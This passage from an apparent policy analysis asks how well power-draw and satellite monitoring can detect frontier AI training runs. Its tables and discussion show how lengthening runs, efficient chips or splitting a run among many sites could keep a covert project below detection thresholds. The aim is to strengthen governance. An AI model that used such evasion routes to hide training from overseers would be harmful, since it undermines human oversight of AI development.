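| Detection level | 10²⁶ FLOP (23 MW today) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (116 MW today) | 10²⁷ FLOP (231 MW today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 MW (a 50 MW connection) | Already below | 3.3 | 6.6 |
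| 20 MW | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 MW | 2.3 | 12 | 23 |
| 1 MW | 23 | 116 | 231 |
| 500 kW | 46 | 230 | 460 |
| 100 kW | 230 | 1,160 | 2,310 |

The 20 MW and 500 kW rows take the figures in the rules at face value, without adjusting for peak load or IT power.

A tenfold gain would take the smallest run below 10 MW and leave the middle one slightly above it. Nvidia's Rubin chips already provide part of that gain. On paper, 8-bit training on them would bring the middle run down to about 21 MW.

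These multipliers apply to the whole facility. A technology that affected only 95% of the facility's energy use would have to make that part about 26 times as efficient to bring the middle run below 10 MW.

Better detection would counteract gains in hardware efficiency. If analysts learned to recognise 1 MW sites as reliably as 10 MW ones, the middle run would need a 116-fold efficiency gain to escape notice, instead of a 12-fold one. At recent rates of chip improvement, this would give monitors 7 to 10 more years in which to notice a run of fixed size. The extra time would be about two years if a developer only wanted to match the abilities of a given model, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed.

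### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle run and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Facility power | Gain needed to get below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 days, 2 pJ per FLOP) | 116 MW | 12 |
| Compute falls to 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 MW | 2.3 |
| Compute rises to 10²⁷ FLOP | 231 MW | 23 |
| Run lasts a year | 32 MW | 3.2 |
| Energy halves to 1 pJ per FLOP | 58 MW | 5.8 |
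| Energy doubles to 4 pJ per FLOP | 231 MW | 23 |

Compute affects the power most, changing it tenfold across its range, compared with fourfold for energy per operation and 3.65-fold for duration. Compute and duration together change the power by a factor of 36.5, more than the first tenfold gain in efficiency would. The power falls from 231 MW for 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days to 6.3 MW for 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

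A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year would draw less than 10 MW on hardware that developers can buy today. With 8-bit training on GB200s, it would draw about 3 MW.

If all three inputs vary at once, the power ranges from 3.2 MW to 463 MW. Few real runs would be at either extreme, but a monitor who looked only for sites of around 100 MW could miss a frontier run even with existing technology.

Monitors can use disclosures like Anthropic's to narrow the range for compute, and sales records to help identify which chips a developer is using. The run's duration is harder to estimate because the developer chooses it.

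An agreement could take duration out of the calculation by limiting computing speed, since power is speed multiplied by energy per operation. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected limit speed as well as total compute, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the other to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 2 pJ per FLOP, these speeds correspond to 20 MW and 200 MW if the limits count useful operations. If they count the chips' maximum speed, the figures fall to 8 MW and 80 MW at 40% utilisation.

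A developer that obeyed the lower limit would need at least 116 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that slightly exceeded the limit would be hard to detect from outside, and harder still as hardware became more efficient. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would need only 2 MW.

### Why H100-equivalents mislead

The classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on was tested on sites of known power, and the tests showed that satellites can find most sites of about 10 MW. Studies of detection often give the size of a site in H100-equivalents instead. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW for each one, so a 10 MW site would have about 10,000 of them, but with more efficient hardware a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use less power, and the 10 MW result would not show that satellites could find it.

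An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, not power, so if hardware became ten times as efficient, 10,000 of them would draw about 1 MW instead of 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to miss a site that small.

The conversion is already out of date for new chips. The table uses the 8-bit speeds and facility power given earlier for each chip.

| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Power of 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site |
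|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption | 1 kW | 10 MW | 10,000 |
| H100, including cooling | 1.56 kW | 16 MW | 6,400 |
| GB200 | 0.74 kW | 7.4 MW | 13,500 |
| Rubin | 0.29 kW | 2.9 MW | 35,000 |
| Ten times better than the assumption | 0.1 kW | 1 MW | 100,000 |

With Rubin chips, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw less power than the 3.2 MW data centre that the classifier missed. A monitor who used the old conversion would expect to find the site.

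Which of two sites looks bigger can depend on whether they are measured in power or in H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 MW against 946 MW. But Epoch AI projected that New Carlisle would reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, while Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. On those figures, each H100-equivalent takes about 1.3 kW of IT power at New Carlisle and 0.85 kW at Colossus 2.

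Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 43% more computing from each megawatt every year, close to the 40% trend for chips. A detection level stated in H100-equivalents would need revising at about the same rate.

H100-equivalents are still a sensible unit for deciding which sites an operator must declare, because they measure how much computing a site can do.

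### Several sites

The figures so far assume that each run uses a single site. If a developer splits a run equally among several sites, each site draws the total power divided by the number of sites. The middle run would draw 116 MW at one site, 23 MW at each of five, or just under 10 MW at each of 12. To an observer looking at one building, splitting a run among 12 sites would reduce the power draw as much as a twelvefold gain in efficiency.

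Developers already train across campuses. Google has not disclosed how many chips it used for an early Gemini model, but Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates of 12 to 19 clusters with 4,096 chips each, in an unknown number of data centres. A secret project would spread out a run to avoid detection, but Epoch AI thinks commercial developers may be able to use the same approach to grow runs beyond the power any one site can get. Each site would still be enormous and easy to see.

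Scher and Thiergart worry more about a state that wants to break an agreement. In their example, it divides 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. Each would draw about 6 MW, for a total of about 120 MW, close to the power of the middle run. They think such a state could afford this even if it cost 30% more than using one site, and could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts of power, though not easily. Rahman (2026) found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that dispersed training could weaken rules that apply to individual sites.

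Dividing a run among several sites has drawbacks for a secret project. The run would still need at least as many chips and as much electricity in total, along with more buildings and more people who know about them. Monitors would also have more chances to find a site. If each of 12 sites had a 20% chance of discovery, independently of the others, monitors would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. The real chance would probably be lower, because the same precautions would protect every site. Inspectors who found one small site would also have to work out that it was part of something larger.

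### How much use power monitoring would still be

There is a strong case that power monitoring fails after one or two tenfold gains in efficiency. The smallest of the three runs would drop below 10 MW with a gain of only 2.3 times, and a longer schedule alone could reduce its power that much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement whose inspectors cannot find hidden sites "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

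Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this case. In reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user 2001zhaozhao argued that covert projects are easier than the designers of Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. The user's reasons were that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Both reduce the power a run needs without any change in hardware.

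If compute becomes a poor guide to what a model can do, regulators may need to measure something else. McCandlish wants them to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual runs, according to IT之家. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. More efficient hardware would not weaken a limit like this, but outsiders can't work out a model's loss from its electricity use or satellite images, so they would have to rely on the developer or inspect the model.

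Power monitoring is most worth keeping for the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. A run that used the whole site would draw roughly 2,000 MW on average, or 20 MW on hardware 100 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest run could soon use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That would take about 700 MW on Rubin chips, and a further tenfold gain in efficiency would cut it to 70 MW.

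However, most of these sites are publicly known because their owners announce them and apply for permits. Power readings can help inspectors check such a site, but monitors would rarely need them to find it. The pessimistic view is more convincing when the task is to find a secret run close to a legal limit.

Chip tracking could help power monitoring stay useful for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement successfully tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Any site they missed would be limited to the chips it already had, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would still need 11–45 MW on today's H100s and GB200s, however efficient new chips became.

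This protection would be imperfect. If chips became ten or a hundred times as fast, a secret project would need to divert far fewer of them, and a small theft in transit might be enough. Better algorithms would also let a site with old chips train models as capable as today's with less and less power.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to slow both trends by restricting research into more efficient AI chips and into training methods that greatly reduce the compute a model needs. Governments may struggle to enforce these restrictions, because designing a chip or an algorithm takes much less equipment than a frontier training run.

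At declared sites, the treaty would combine power readings with inspectors, cameras and controls on the chips. According to its commentary, readings from a site's perimeter would give "some clues" about what is happening inside, but not enough to be confident that nobody is breaking the rules.

Monitoring sites may be enough if the operators are not determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart think it could work for a government regulating its own companies. Between rival states, they would monitor both sites and chips but trust the chip monitoring more.
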